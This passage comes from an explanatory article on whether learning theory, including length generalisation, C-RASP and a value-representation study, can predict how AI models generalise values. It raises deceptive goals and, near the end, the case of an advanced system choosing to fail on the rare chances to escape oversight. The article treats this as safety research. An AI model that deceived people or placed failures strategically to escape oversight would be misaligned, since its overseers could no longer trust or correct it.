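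The agenda also suggests that deceptive goals "probably require" length generalisation, along with the ability to use facts learned in training that are not in the prompt. It doesn't explain why, and its notion of length may be looser than a count of tokens. The institute's wider programme has funded 60 projects, in fields including learning theory, from a pool that UK AISI puts at £27 million.

These predictions have a mixed record, though. C-RASP did slightly better than a baseline that always predicts failure when tested on small transformers, but did worse than that baseline on pretrained language models. A safety decision would need more reliable predictions.

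### Where the comparison breaks down

The most serious difficulty is that nobody has a program for a goal or a value. The proof that parity is outside C-RASP relies on a formal definition of parity, but no formal rule gives the honest response in every situation, so researchers can't prove a similar result for "be honest".

It may be possible to predict generalisation without a program. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied how training a model on one value changes its behaviour on others. They took 66 values from the constitution in which Anthropic, an AI company, describes how its models should behave. They trained four base models on 49 of these values, one value at a time, and measured the effect on all 66. They used the results to check predictions made from the models before this training.

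The best methods compared what happened inside a model when it processed responses supporting a value and responses opposing it. If two values produced similar internal differences, training on one was more likely to strengthen the other. These predictions had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the measured effects, compared with 0.05 for predictions based on written descriptions of the values. The highest correlation any method of this kind could reach was 0.89.

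This is real predictive power, and the failure of the written descriptions is a reason to be careful about relying on a value's name. But with a correlation of 0.45, many individual predictions will be wrong. The behaviour was also scored by another language model, so the scores are estimates, unlike the answer to a parity problem, which can be computed exactly.

The results are also hard to apply when the pretraining data are unknown. Under the theorem about new dimensions, it matters whether the training data contained no examples or a few, and outsiders usually can't tell which is true of a pretrained model. This is less of a problem for developers, who can search their own data. They still have to decide what to search for, which is easy for strings longer than 50 symbols but hard for situations that resemble a future opportunity to deceive someone.

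Pretrained models also depart from the theory, but fine-tuning one on known lengths restored the predicted pattern. The departures are therefore weak evidence against the theory, though they show how little it predicts when the training lengths are unknown.

UK AISI also points out that a sufficiently advanced system could choose where to fail, whereas learning theory usually guarantees success on all but a small share of cases and treats the failures as random. An error rate of one in a thousand would be tolerable if the errors fell on trivial requests, but disastrous if they fell on the few that gave the system a chance to escape oversight. Experiments on length have no counterpart to this, since parity errors occur wherever the learned rule is wrong.

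For that problem, the kind of guarantee matters more than the size of the error. A bound on average error, such as the one from Golowich and colleagues, would not rule out deliberately chosen failures. Huang and colleagues' theorem would rule them out, but only for an idealised learner and an exactly defined task.
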